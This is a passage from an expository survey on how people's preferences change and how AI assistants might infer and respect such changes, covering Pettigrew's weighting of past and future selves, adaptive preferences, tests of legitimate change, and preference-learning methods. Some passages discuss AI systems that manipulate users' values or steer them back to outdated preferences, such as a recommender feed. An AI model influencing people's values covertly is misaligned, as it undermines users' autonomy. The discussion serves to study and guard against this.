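Isaak is 90% sure it will be menu 2, and Jeremy is 90% sure it will be menu 1. Both prefer the Italian restaurant, with expected utilities of 2.1 to 1.9 for Isaak and 3.7 to 2.9 for Jeremy. But if we average their beliefs, which makes the menus equally likely, and separately average their utilities, the Thai restaurant has the higher expected utility, 4 to 2.5. Isaak and Jeremy both preferred the Italian only because they had different beliefs about the menu. Pettigrew concludes that we should combine the reasons behind people's judgements rather than the judgements themselves.

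For the selves of one person, he averages their utilities but not their beliefs. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. Present beliefs should already take account of any real evidence that past and future beliefs provide. All the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate of the facts, but they want different things from life, so they could complain if the present self considered only its own desires.

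The argument for using a weighted average is that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Aneri's present self gives conservation 10 and police work 3, while the officer gives them 1 and 11. One possible compromise takes the higher number for each job, 10 and 11. If we plot these pairs on a graph and measure straight-line distances, this compromise is 8 units from the present self and 9 from the officer. The simple average, 5.5 and 7, is only about 6 units from each. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti generalises this by showing that weighted averages are the only compromises for which no alternative is closer to every self.

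The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences for each job, the compromise of 10 and 11 is still 8 units from the present self and 9 from the other. The average is now 8.5 from both, so it is no longer closer to the present self than the compromise is. Pettigrew excludes this measure with a condition about swaps. If two people rank a pair of options the same way and one of them then exchanges the options' utilities, the condition requires that the two people move further apart, and by the same amount for every swap of the same size. Straight-line distance satisfies this condition, but the sum of differences does not. Readers who find the condition less obvious than averaging itself will not learn much from the proof.

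The argument also doesn't show that more than one self should count, since giving the present self a weight of 1 still produces a weighted average. Pettigrew has a separate objection to counting only the present self. People who always decided by their present values could never choose to abandon them unless doing so happened to serve those same values.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Averaging the selves' utilities makes sense only if a utility of 10 means the same thing for every self. Since the zero and unit of each self's scale are arbitrary, the utilities must first be converted to a common scale.

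One proposal is to give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who kept imagining worse and worse tortures would thereby raise the utility of a lemon ice cream. Another proposal is to match the selves' scales using something that has not changed, which might be how much Aneri and the officer each prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. That would fix the unit but not the zero, and the zero matters because the two careers lead to different later selves. Adding 2 to all the officer's utilities leaves her preferences the same but raises her utility for police work from 11 to 13. Aneri should then join the police if *w* is below 3/10 instead of 1/8.

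Pettigrew's solution is to match a change in utility over time with a difference in utility at one time. Suppose that before joining the police, Aneri gave conservation work a utility of 10, police work 3 and unemployment 2, so she preferred conservation work to unemployment by 8. If she later judges that her liking for police work has grown by that same amount, its utility for her as an officer is 3 + 8 = 11. A second such comparison, for another outcome, fixes the rest of the scale. This method requires her to compare differences, but not to sense the absolute strength of a desire.

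This seems possible for someone who has lived through the change, but Aneri has to decide before it happens. She could ask serving officers how their values changed. If she relies on imagination instead, projection bias may mislead her. If she foresees only half the change, she will predict that as an officer she would value police work at 7 instead of 11, and she will then choose conservation whatever the weights.

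### When the weights move

People can also change how they weight their selves. Suppose Fernando now values donating part of his pension at 10 and keeping it for his children at 4, while his retired self will value them at 4 and 10. At each time, he gives a weight of 0.6 to the self who is deciding and 0.4 to the other. Today, donating scores 7.6 and keeping the money scores 6.4. After he retires, the scores are reversed. He will then want to reverse his decision, even though he has followed the same rule and foreseen the change in his values.

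A dealer could profit from such reversals, though Pettigrew denies that this makes them irrational. Fixed weights would prevent the reversals, but he thinks the only principled fixed weights would be equal ones. He objects that people might feel alienated from decisions in which their present values count for no more than their past or future ones, and that equal weights make it too attractive to adapt one's values to the world.

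Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign against the oppression or learn to approve of it. If they learn to approve, their past and present selves rate the result 2 and their future self rates it 9, an average of 4.3. If they campaign, the society improves somewhat, and all three selves rate the result 4. Equal weights therefore favour learning to approve, even though the campaign would succeed. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values, at least about the outcomes at stake, are further from one's present values, and perhaps no weight to selves with impermissible values. If the approving self has a weight of 0.2, the average for learning to approve falls to 3.4, below the 4 for campaigning.

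The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose that an adoptive parent will grow to like their child's temperament before they can tell what it is. If the child is an introvert, the parent will come to value having an introvert at 10 and an extrovert at −6, and the reverse if the child is an extrovert. If we treat having this child as a single outcome, the parent will value it at 2, because they will still think both temperaments equally likely. But if we treat the two temperaments as separate outcomes, the parent will value the one that occurs at 10. Pettigrew proposes using a description detailed enough to include everything that any of the person's selves cares about, which here gives a value of 10.

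### A poet, an atheist and a musician

Derek Parfit wrote that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to go swimming this afternoon usually wants to go only if they still feel like it then. Parfit, however, had wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He asked whether this gave him a reason to try to write poems after he had lost the desire. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

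Parfit and James Griffin offered a case against Brandt's view. A lifelong atheist, whom Pettigrew calls Bill, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew doesn't think this shows that past values count, because he suspects that Bill's values have not really changed and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda, by contrast, is an atheist who finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Most people would let her call a priest, because her values really have changed.

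Pettigrew gives a better example, Blandine, who wanted for years to make music in a band. She gave up time with friends to practise and study, which helped her win a university place. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study particle physics. Suppose her past selves value the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present and future selves value them at 5 and 8. She should join the band if her past selves together get more than 3/11 of the total weight, or about 27%.

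Pettigrew argues that Blandine's past preferences deserve some weight by comparing her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pleasures to educate Roshni and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take that hope into account. Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifices owe that person's preferences some weight, even when that person is their own past self. The cases differ in that Roshni's grandmother still had her hope when she died, while Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, later selves replaced the earlier ones, who never gave up their hopes.

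His definition of a sacrifice weakens this argument. To prevent people from using favours as moral blackmail, he says that an action done in the hope of a return is an investment and creates no obligation. A girl who practised so that she would become a musician was therefore investing. If she practised to give her older self a choice, she made a sacrifice, but her older self respects that intention by freely choosing physics.

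### Fernando and Fernanda

Pettigrew finds few rules of rationality that fix the weights. He instead offers considerations, most of which extend Parfit's defence of discounting by giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. In a 2021 essay, he describes something like a moral duty to one's other selves, but says it leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

The choice can even depend on how many selves we count. If we count one present self and one later self, Aneri's present self needs a weight of only 1/8 to keep her out of the police. But if we count a separate self for each of 40 years as an officer, her present self needs almost six times the weight of each later self to reach 1/8. If all 41 selves have equal weight, her present self has a weight of only 1/41, so she should join.

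Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use. In the version of the case that Burri discusses, Fernando wants to give to charity now but will later prefer to commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's considerations favour Fernando's present self, so he should commit himself to charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same considerations, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give her retired self more weight, because that self's values are morally better. The theory permits this, as it permits almost any weights, but doesn't require it. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, arguing that no work in decision theory can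 do much better.

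## Which changes of preference deserve to count

A later self may deserve more weight because its values are better, as Burri suggests Fernanda's are, or less because of how it acquired them, for example through a cult. A change of preference is *legitimate* if the way it came about gives the new preference a claim to be respected. Even when new choices clearly reflect a changed preference rather than noise, people can disagree about whether the change was legitimate.

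### The fox who gave up on the grapes

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. The political theorist Jon Elster took this as his model of *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In his sense, a preference is adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available without the person noticing.

Elster criticized the utilitarian view that a good policy satisfies people's preferences. On this view, fencing off the vineyard is no loss to the fox, even though he stopped wanting the grapes only because he was convinced he couldn't have them. If people always came to want whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, and their preferences would be no help in choosing a policy. Similarly, the agent that used Dynamic Preference Inference gave fairness less weight when it expected to do badly at it.

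The fable leaves it unclear whether the fox's beliefs or his tastes have changed. He may wrongly believe the grapes are sour, which one bite would correct, or he may no longer care for grapes like these, however sweet they are. Elster is concerned with the change in desire, and treats wishful thinking about the facts as a separate phenomenon.

Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with *character planning*, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances. Suppose two theatre lovers move to a remote village. One decides to take up hill walking and comes to love it. The other gradually starts to think that theatre was always overrated. Elster expects the unnoticed adjustment to go too far, so that the second person thinks less of theatre than the move required. He also expects it to reverse easily if the person moves back to the city, whereas changes from learning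 and experience usually last.

### Learning to want little

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar worry to poverty and oppression in *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures. He argued that people whom society treats badly adjust their desires to what is feasible, and "may have the courage to desire little". Satisfying those few desires does not show that their lives are going well.

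The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports one of Sen's main pieces of evidence in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. 45.6% of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. If a clinic covering equal numbers of widows and widowers had allotted its places in proportion to these complaints, about 5% of the places would have gone to widows.

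In the survey, the widows and widowers reported how healthy they were. The widows' answers may reflect a low standard of what counts as healthy, and they don't show that the widows wanted health any less than the widowers did. Sen himself says that people who have no hope of getting something may not desire it, even though they still value it.

Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water and electricity. Some critics of Nussbaum argue that such women had preferred better conditions all along and lacked only information about them, which would make the change belief-driven.

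This explanation fits Jayamma less well. She worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She knew about the pay gap but accepted it as how things were and didn't regard it as a wrong.

Nussbaum also thinks that Elster condemns too much. Children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the idea, and she gave up her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world. Such people have adjusted to what they can get, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum argues that to explain why Jayamma's adjustment is worse, Elster needs a theory of what people have a right to expect, which includes equal pay but not a career in opera.

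In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner offered a different defence of adaptive preferences, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. On his view, someone may reasonably go on preferring what they have settled for if they endorse that preference on reflection. Bruckner admits that it is hard to say what kind of reflection is enough. People can reflectively endorse inconsistent preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. The answer matters in Jayamma's case, because she might have endorsed her acceptance of the lower wage until she heard someone argue that she had a right to more.

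### How the change came about

These disputes suggest three tests of a legitimate change. One concerns the process that produced it, another whether the person wants to have the new preference, and another whether the new preference is better. We can try them on five people:

- a pupil whose teacher gets her to love reading
- a nervous traveller whose therapist cures his fear of flying
- Brenda, the atheist who found God while looking at the *Pietà*
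- a heroin user
- a man whose video feed fills with conspiracy material until he wants nothing to do with doctors or his old friends

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, develops a test of how a preference was formed. He argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they result from *covert influence*, which he defines as an influence that has to be hidden from the person to explain their preference. Unconscious formation can't be the whole problem, since hunger and tiredness also produce preferences unconsciously without harming autonomy.

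He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may come to see the desire as an alien craving. Either way, they no longer sincerely hold a preference that only the frames explain. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises his only reason is that he can't reach them.

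The pupil passes this test because she can learn exactly how her teacher made books exciting and love them no less. The traveller, who asked for treatment, also passes. Colburn notes that people can even knowingly choose a covert method, such as going to an expert in hidden persuasion. The man with the video feed thinks that evidence persuaded him. The influence was covert if he would lose interest on learning that the system chose each video to keep him watching, but not if he would be unmoved and cite the videos' arguments.

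Colburn says that an outsider will not take a brainwashed cult member's account of seeing the light at face value. People may disagree about Brenda's conversion, though. A believer may accept her account of it, while an atheist may attribute it to a powerful work of art and a lonely year.

A test for covert influence is too narrow on its own. The heroin user may know that the drug produces the craving, but knowing this does not weaken it. Jayamma also seems to have understood that she accepted her wage because she couldn't change it. Colburn claims that people must be free of covert influence to decide for themselves what is valuable, but leaves open whether this is enough.

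The AI researcher Nora Ammann uses a broader idea, self-determination, in her preliminary account of legitimate change. Roughly, a process is suspect if it damages a person's ability to direct how their own values develop. Heroin does this even when the user understands what is happening. Ammann grants that self-determination does not settle every case. Fernando would be exercising it if he signed away part of his pension, but this would leave his retired self less able to act on different values.

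In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Ammann applies this distinction to AI. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are problematic and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Designers therefore have to avoid building systems that change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. The assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model, which pulls people back towards an outdated picture of themselves, risks preventing legitimate changes even though it never persuades anyone of anything new. To apply Ammann's distinction, designers would still need a moral judgement about which influences are acceptable, and a formal model can't supply one.

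### Wanting to want something

A *higher-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such preferences central to the study of free will in a 1971 paper. He described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and a willing addict, who is content to be moved by it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin later defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary preferences and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

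Pettigrew considers a rule for decisions based on this idea, which he calls the Utility of Utility Solution. His example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. Giang would like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about fun, as his friend Gail does, and he expects her attitude to rub off on him if he sees more of her. In one version of the rule, he should score each option *a* by

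*S*(*a*) = Σ *vᵢ* × *uᵢ*(*a*)

where each *uᵢ* is a utility function he could have, and *vᵢ* is how much he values having it. Suppose that he now gives a serious debate 10 and an evening with Gail 4, and that with the values he would like to have he would give them 8 and 9. If he values having his present utilities at 0.1 and the others at 0.9, the debate scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and the evening with Gail scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. He should see Gail, although by his present utilities he would choose the debate.

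This seems right for Giang, but Pettigrew objects that higher-order preferences often change along with the lower ones. Someone may prefer to remain childless and be glad to have that preference, then become a parent, prefer being one, and be glad to have that preference too. They would have to choose between two sets of higher-order preferences, and looking to a third level may only repeat the problem.

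He also denies that higher-order preferences have any special authority. When Giang finds that his preferences at the two levels conflict, he could learn to enjoy jokes, but he could equally decide that there is nothing wrong with being serious. In the same way, someone who believes that it is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C can restore consistency by giving up either opinion.

An example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman strengthens this objection. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she were free of such disobedient desires. If higher-order preferences determined autonomy, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be the more autonomous attitude. Colburn adds that the wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptive preference, formed in a society that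 offered independent women very little.

Whether a change counts can also depend on when we ask the person. Before the therapy, the traveller wanted to lose his fear, and afterwards he is glad he did. At six, the pupil had no opinion about what sort of reader to become, and Brenda would have hated the thought of praying. If the person must endorse a change in advance, the pupil and Brenda both fail the test. If later endorsement is enough, the man with the video feed passes too, since he is proud of having woken up. So does the parent who took a pill that removed all concern for their child and now sees nothing to regret.

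### Whether the new preference is better

We could instead ask whether the new preference is better than the old one. Pettigrew doubts that this helps when both are rational, because we would have to judge by either the old values or the new ones. To avoid choosing between them, we need a standard of value outside the person's preferences.

One attempt to avoid an outside standard appeals to what the person would prefer after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. We can make a good guess for the man with the video feed, because much of what he now wants depends on false claims. Brenda's preferences are harder to guess, because the relevant information would include whether God exists.

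Another approach is to ask people who have lived both ways. John Stuart Mill thought it significant that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. Similarly, Nussbaum reports that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back to living as they did before. This is some evidence that their lives improved, but the parent who took the pill would not choose to go back either. The women's case is more convincing because clean water prevents disease whether or not anyone wants it.

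Nussbaum therefore uses an outside standard, a list of central human capabilities that includes health and bodily integrity. The list is much less ambitious than a single correct utility function. It gives a reason to regard it as progress when a woman stops accepting domestic violence, but it doesn't rank physics above music. Nussbaum also limits the risk of paternalism by making capability the political goal. On this view, a government should ensure that everyone *can* eat well but should not stop anyone from fasting.

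The risk remains when outsiders apply such a standard to people who disagree with it. Many people assume that disability makes life worse. Many disabled people deny this, and an outsider could dismiss their denial as an adaptive preference. Jessica Begon, in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, warns that widespread mistrust of such groups is a serious injustice, but also that we can miss injustice if we take every report of satisfaction at face value.

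A better preference can come from an unacceptable process. If a doctor secretly gave a smoker a drug that made cigarettes disgusting, the smoker's new preference would be healthier, but the smoker could legitimately object to having been drugged.

### Working towards a value

Giang already knows roughly what he would like to value, and can see it in Gail. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who know much less about the values they are trying to acquire. A student takes a music appreciation class because she senses that there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. Her present tastes don't fully justify the effort, and she can't yet state the better reason she hopes to acquire.

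Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the person does not yet fully grasp. A good grade alone would not satisfy the student, because she thinks her present understanding is inadequate and expects to improve it. Stigler and Becker would say she is building skill to get more of something she has always wanted, whereas Callard thinks she is learning to value something new, largely through her own effort.

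This explains how a person can take part in a change that their earlier preferences could not fully endorse. It lets the pupil claim her love of reading as her own, once she is old enough to pick difficult books and persist with them. It could also apply to Brenda if she had spent years attending services, hoping to understand what believers saw in them, instead of converting in an afternoon.

But effort and a sense that there is more to understand are not enough to make a change of preference legitimate. A cult recruit may study for years towards an enlightenment that the leader keeps just out of reach, and the man with the video feed may spend every evening on what he calls research. To say that the music student is learning while these two are going astray, we need to believe that the music has value.

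### Where the tests agree

| Case | Process | Higher-order preferences | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Passes | Passes later; no view before | Passes |
| Traveller | Passes | Passes before and after | Passes |
| Brenda | Disputed | Passes only afterwards | Disputed |
| Unwilling heroin user | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Willing heroin user | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Man with the video feed | Depends on what had to stay hidden | Passes only afterwards | Fails |

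The verdict on process here combines Colburn's and Ammann's criteria. The therapy passes all three tests, while the unwilling user's addiction fails them all. The pupil's education also passes all three if her later endorsement is enough, as it has to be for anything adults teach small children.

Accounts of which preference changes should count disagree about a heroin user who craves the drug and is content to crave it. An account based on higher-order preferences has to respect his wish to continue, even though the drug may have produced his contentment as well as his craving. The case for discounting his wish rests on what heroin does to his health and his control over his life.

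If the videos in the feed contain false claims about vaccines, we can reject the preferences that depend on those claims without deciding what makes a life good. But the viewer's dislike of his old friends may outlast the false beliefs, and then we would still have to ask how he acquired it and whether he is better off.

Brenda's conversion is the hardest case to settle, because believers and atheists disagree about both its cause and its value. They can still agree to let her call a priest, because nobody deceived or pressured her, she can still reconsider, and the choice concerns her own life.

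## Inferring preferences that move

An AI assistant has to detect a legitimate change of preference before it can respect it. Most of its evidence comes from people's choices, which depend on their beliefs and how well they plan as well as on their preferences. When someone starts to choose differently, any of these may have changed.

### A husband's bets

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices between bets. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty in a letter to him, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Aumann described a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think she has an even chance of surviving and still prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to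 him without her.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions of the case. In one, the husband gives survival and death a probability of 1/2 each, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. Suppose that a dollar has utility 2 for him if she lives and 1 if she dies. An observer who assumes that a dollar always has utility 1 can explain the same bets by giving survival a probability of 2/3:

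| Value of a bet that pays $1 | If she lives | If she dies |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's own probabilities and utilities | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Observer's explanation | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |

The observer's values are all two-thirds of the husband's, so the two rank all bets in the same order. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give the general rule. A person's choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of each possible situation by any positive number, divide the utilities in that situation by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

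Now suppose that a week later the husband is indifferent between a dollar if she lives and a dollar if she dies. Either of two changes would lead him to make the same bets. He may have lowered his estimate of her chance of survival to 1/3, which would be a belief-driven change. Or he may still think the chances are even but have come to terms with living alone, so that money would now matter equally to him either way, which would be a change in taste.

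Savage replied by redescribing what the husband can win as "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", which writes his tastes into the outcome. Baccelli objects that this requires the husband to rank impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking the husband to compare imaginary lotteries instead. In two of these, his wife has a 50% chance of living. One pays him $100 only if she lives, and the other pays him $200 only if she dies. If he finds them equally good, money matters half as much to him without her. The lotteries state the probabilities, so his own beliefs don't affect his answer. Once we know his utilities, we can work out his beliefs from his real bets. But nobody can offer him a lottery over his wife's life, so he has to answer in words.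 Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs evidence about preferences that goes beyond choices. Even this method can't recover the beliefs of a husband to whom money would mean nothing if his wife died, because he would always bet as though she were certain to live.

### Goals and mistakes

An observer who knew exactly what someone believed would still have to decide which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *π* = *p*(*R*). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner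 that ignores the reward function and always produces *π* is enough to prove this.

Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well and later ordered a burger, could fit any of these descriptions:

- She wants the burger and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to be healthy and has given in to temptation.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- She hates burgers and reliably chooses what she likes least.

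Nobody would believe the last two explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Since running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The explanation that Alice wants exactly what she does adds only a few lines to that description. A sensible explanation adds more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so an explanation in which Alice hates burgers is about as simple as one in which she loves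 them.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are longer. But more observation would not remove the difficulty, because they already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the theorem also covers behaviour that changes. If Alice orders salads for a year and then burgers, she may have loved burgers throughout and spent a year denying herself, loved salads throughout and lapsed, or changed her tastes.

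People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. The usual formula for noisy choice is an assumption of this kind, and it describes accidental errors, such as a slip of the finger, better than it describes cravings.

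### The same patients again

Random mistakes are a problem even when everyone agrees on what a mistake is, because a changed answer may be only a slip. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people the same moral questions several times over about a week. Participants saw descriptions of two imaginary patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight characteristics:

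- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- weight
- expected working hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and characteristics in a new order each time so that participants would not recognise them. In one of the easiest, patient A would gain fifteen years of life and patient B only ten, but B was better on everything else, with six more years on the waiting list and no crimes, compared with two for A. In the hardest, each patient was better on four characteristics. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of them completed all five.

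*Response stability* is the share of times that a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, though someone who answered by coin toss all ten times would average about 0.62. Participants changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

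Keswani and colleagues argue that this is more than random noise, because answers varied more when a comparison was a close call by the participant's own standards, when the participant weighed more characteristics, and when they took longer to answer. But a person with fixed preferences would also change their answer more often on close calls. Under the usual formula for noisy choice with *β* = 1, a person picks the better of two options 88% of the time if the options' utilities differ by 2, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. The score also combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart. A participant gets 0.6 for choosing A throughout the first three sessions and B throughout the last two, and also for choosing A six times and B four times in no particular order.

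*Model stability* looks for changes in the reasons behind the answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The score is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.7. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between the score and the time between sessions. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of how someone weighs eight characteristics, so a participant who answers erratically will also seem to change their reasons. The two kinds of stability were in fact strongly correlated, at 0.65.

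Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure and found different patterns of change in the four groups:

| Answers to repeats | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Weighed few characteristics and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Weighed more at first, then simplified in the same way |
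| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Weighed many throughout, with little change in their importance |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Weighed many, with large changes in their importance |

The participants who simplified may have worked out what mattered to them, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. Those with unsteady answers and shifting models may have considered each case afresh, or answered carelessly. They did answer faster than those with unsteady answers and steady models.

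Instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unsteady answers and shifting models than for people who were steady on both measures. The difference was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model predicted every group less well. Noise alone could produce such gaps.

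Keswani and colleagues ran a more informative test by training models on one session and testing them on later ones. For the least steady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant when the training data came from session 1, 3 or 4, and narrowly missed significance for session 2. Constant noise around fixed priorities would make predictions equally bad in every later session, so something seems to have changed. The participants' values may have changed, but growing boredom with the survey could have the same effect.

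The five sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took about eight days in total, or up to two weeks for some people. Data from such a short period can show that one session is an unreliable record of someone's moral preferences, but not how those preferences change over years or what a surgeon would decide about real patients. The data also don't explain why anyone changed their answers, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Those reasons can mislead too, since at the end of the study the participants who relied on the fewest characteristics tended to report using more than their answers suggested.

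### Giving old answers less weight

Direct preference optimisation normally gives old and new comparisons the same weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to preferences that change over time. The method multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for every time step since the comparison was made. Suppose the user preferred short answers ten times in spring and long ones ten times in autumn, and each choice counts as one step. With *γ* = 0.9, the autumn choices have a total weight of about 6.5 and the spring choices about 2.3, so the estimated chance that the user prefers a long answer is 74%. With *γ* = 0.5, the estimate is 99.9%, but it depends almost entirely on the last few choices.

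The method assumes only a known limit on how far preferences move in total, whether they drift or jump. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root for standard methods with fixed preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes about sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

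In the May 2025 version of their paper, they tested the method on the language model Llama 2, using simulated changes in preferences. In some tests, the labels came first from one automated judge and then from another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard methods did. In other tests, survey answers shifted gradually from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. There the method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences stayed the same, it did as well as the standard method.

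In all these tests the newest labels were correct by design, but a real person's recent answer may be a mistake. Suppose a participant in the kidney study chooses patient A eight times and then B twice. If the last two answers were noise, the best estimate is an 80% chance of A next time. Discounting with *γ* = 0.5 gives a 75% chance of B. Keswani and colleagues make the general point that giving recent answers more weight suits a legitimate change, while random error calls for methods that are robust to noise. Discounting also does badly if old preferences return. By next spring, the labels showing that the user liked short answers in spring will have almost no weight. If preferences move further than the assumed limit, the method may discount old labels too slowly and keep serving the old preferences. It also learns from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't account for a system that changes its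 users' preferences.

A related approach updates the estimate continually. The algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps its step size constant so that it can follow a changing reward function. Many learning algorithms instead take smaller and smaller steps so that they settle on one answer. The paper analyses how well its algorithm tracks a reward that jumps at random between different forms, without knowing when or how it will jump. Larger steps follow a jump sooner but make the estimate less steady between jumps. If the reward jumps too often for the step size, the estimate will lag behind or settle between the different forms.

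### Thirsty mice and robot arms

Some changes are not drifts but switches between a few recurring goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer such goals from the movements of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. The mice could drink in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. Earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning made different assumptions about how goals change, and each has a characteristic weakness:

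| Assumption about how goals change | When it fails |
|---|---|
| The mix of goals changes smoothly | A sudden switch looks gradual |
| The chance of a switch depends only on the current goal | The model can't represent thirst or frustration that builds up |
| Goals depend on a fixed number of recent locations | The model misses earlier causes, and remembering just two locations turns 127 states into 16,129 |

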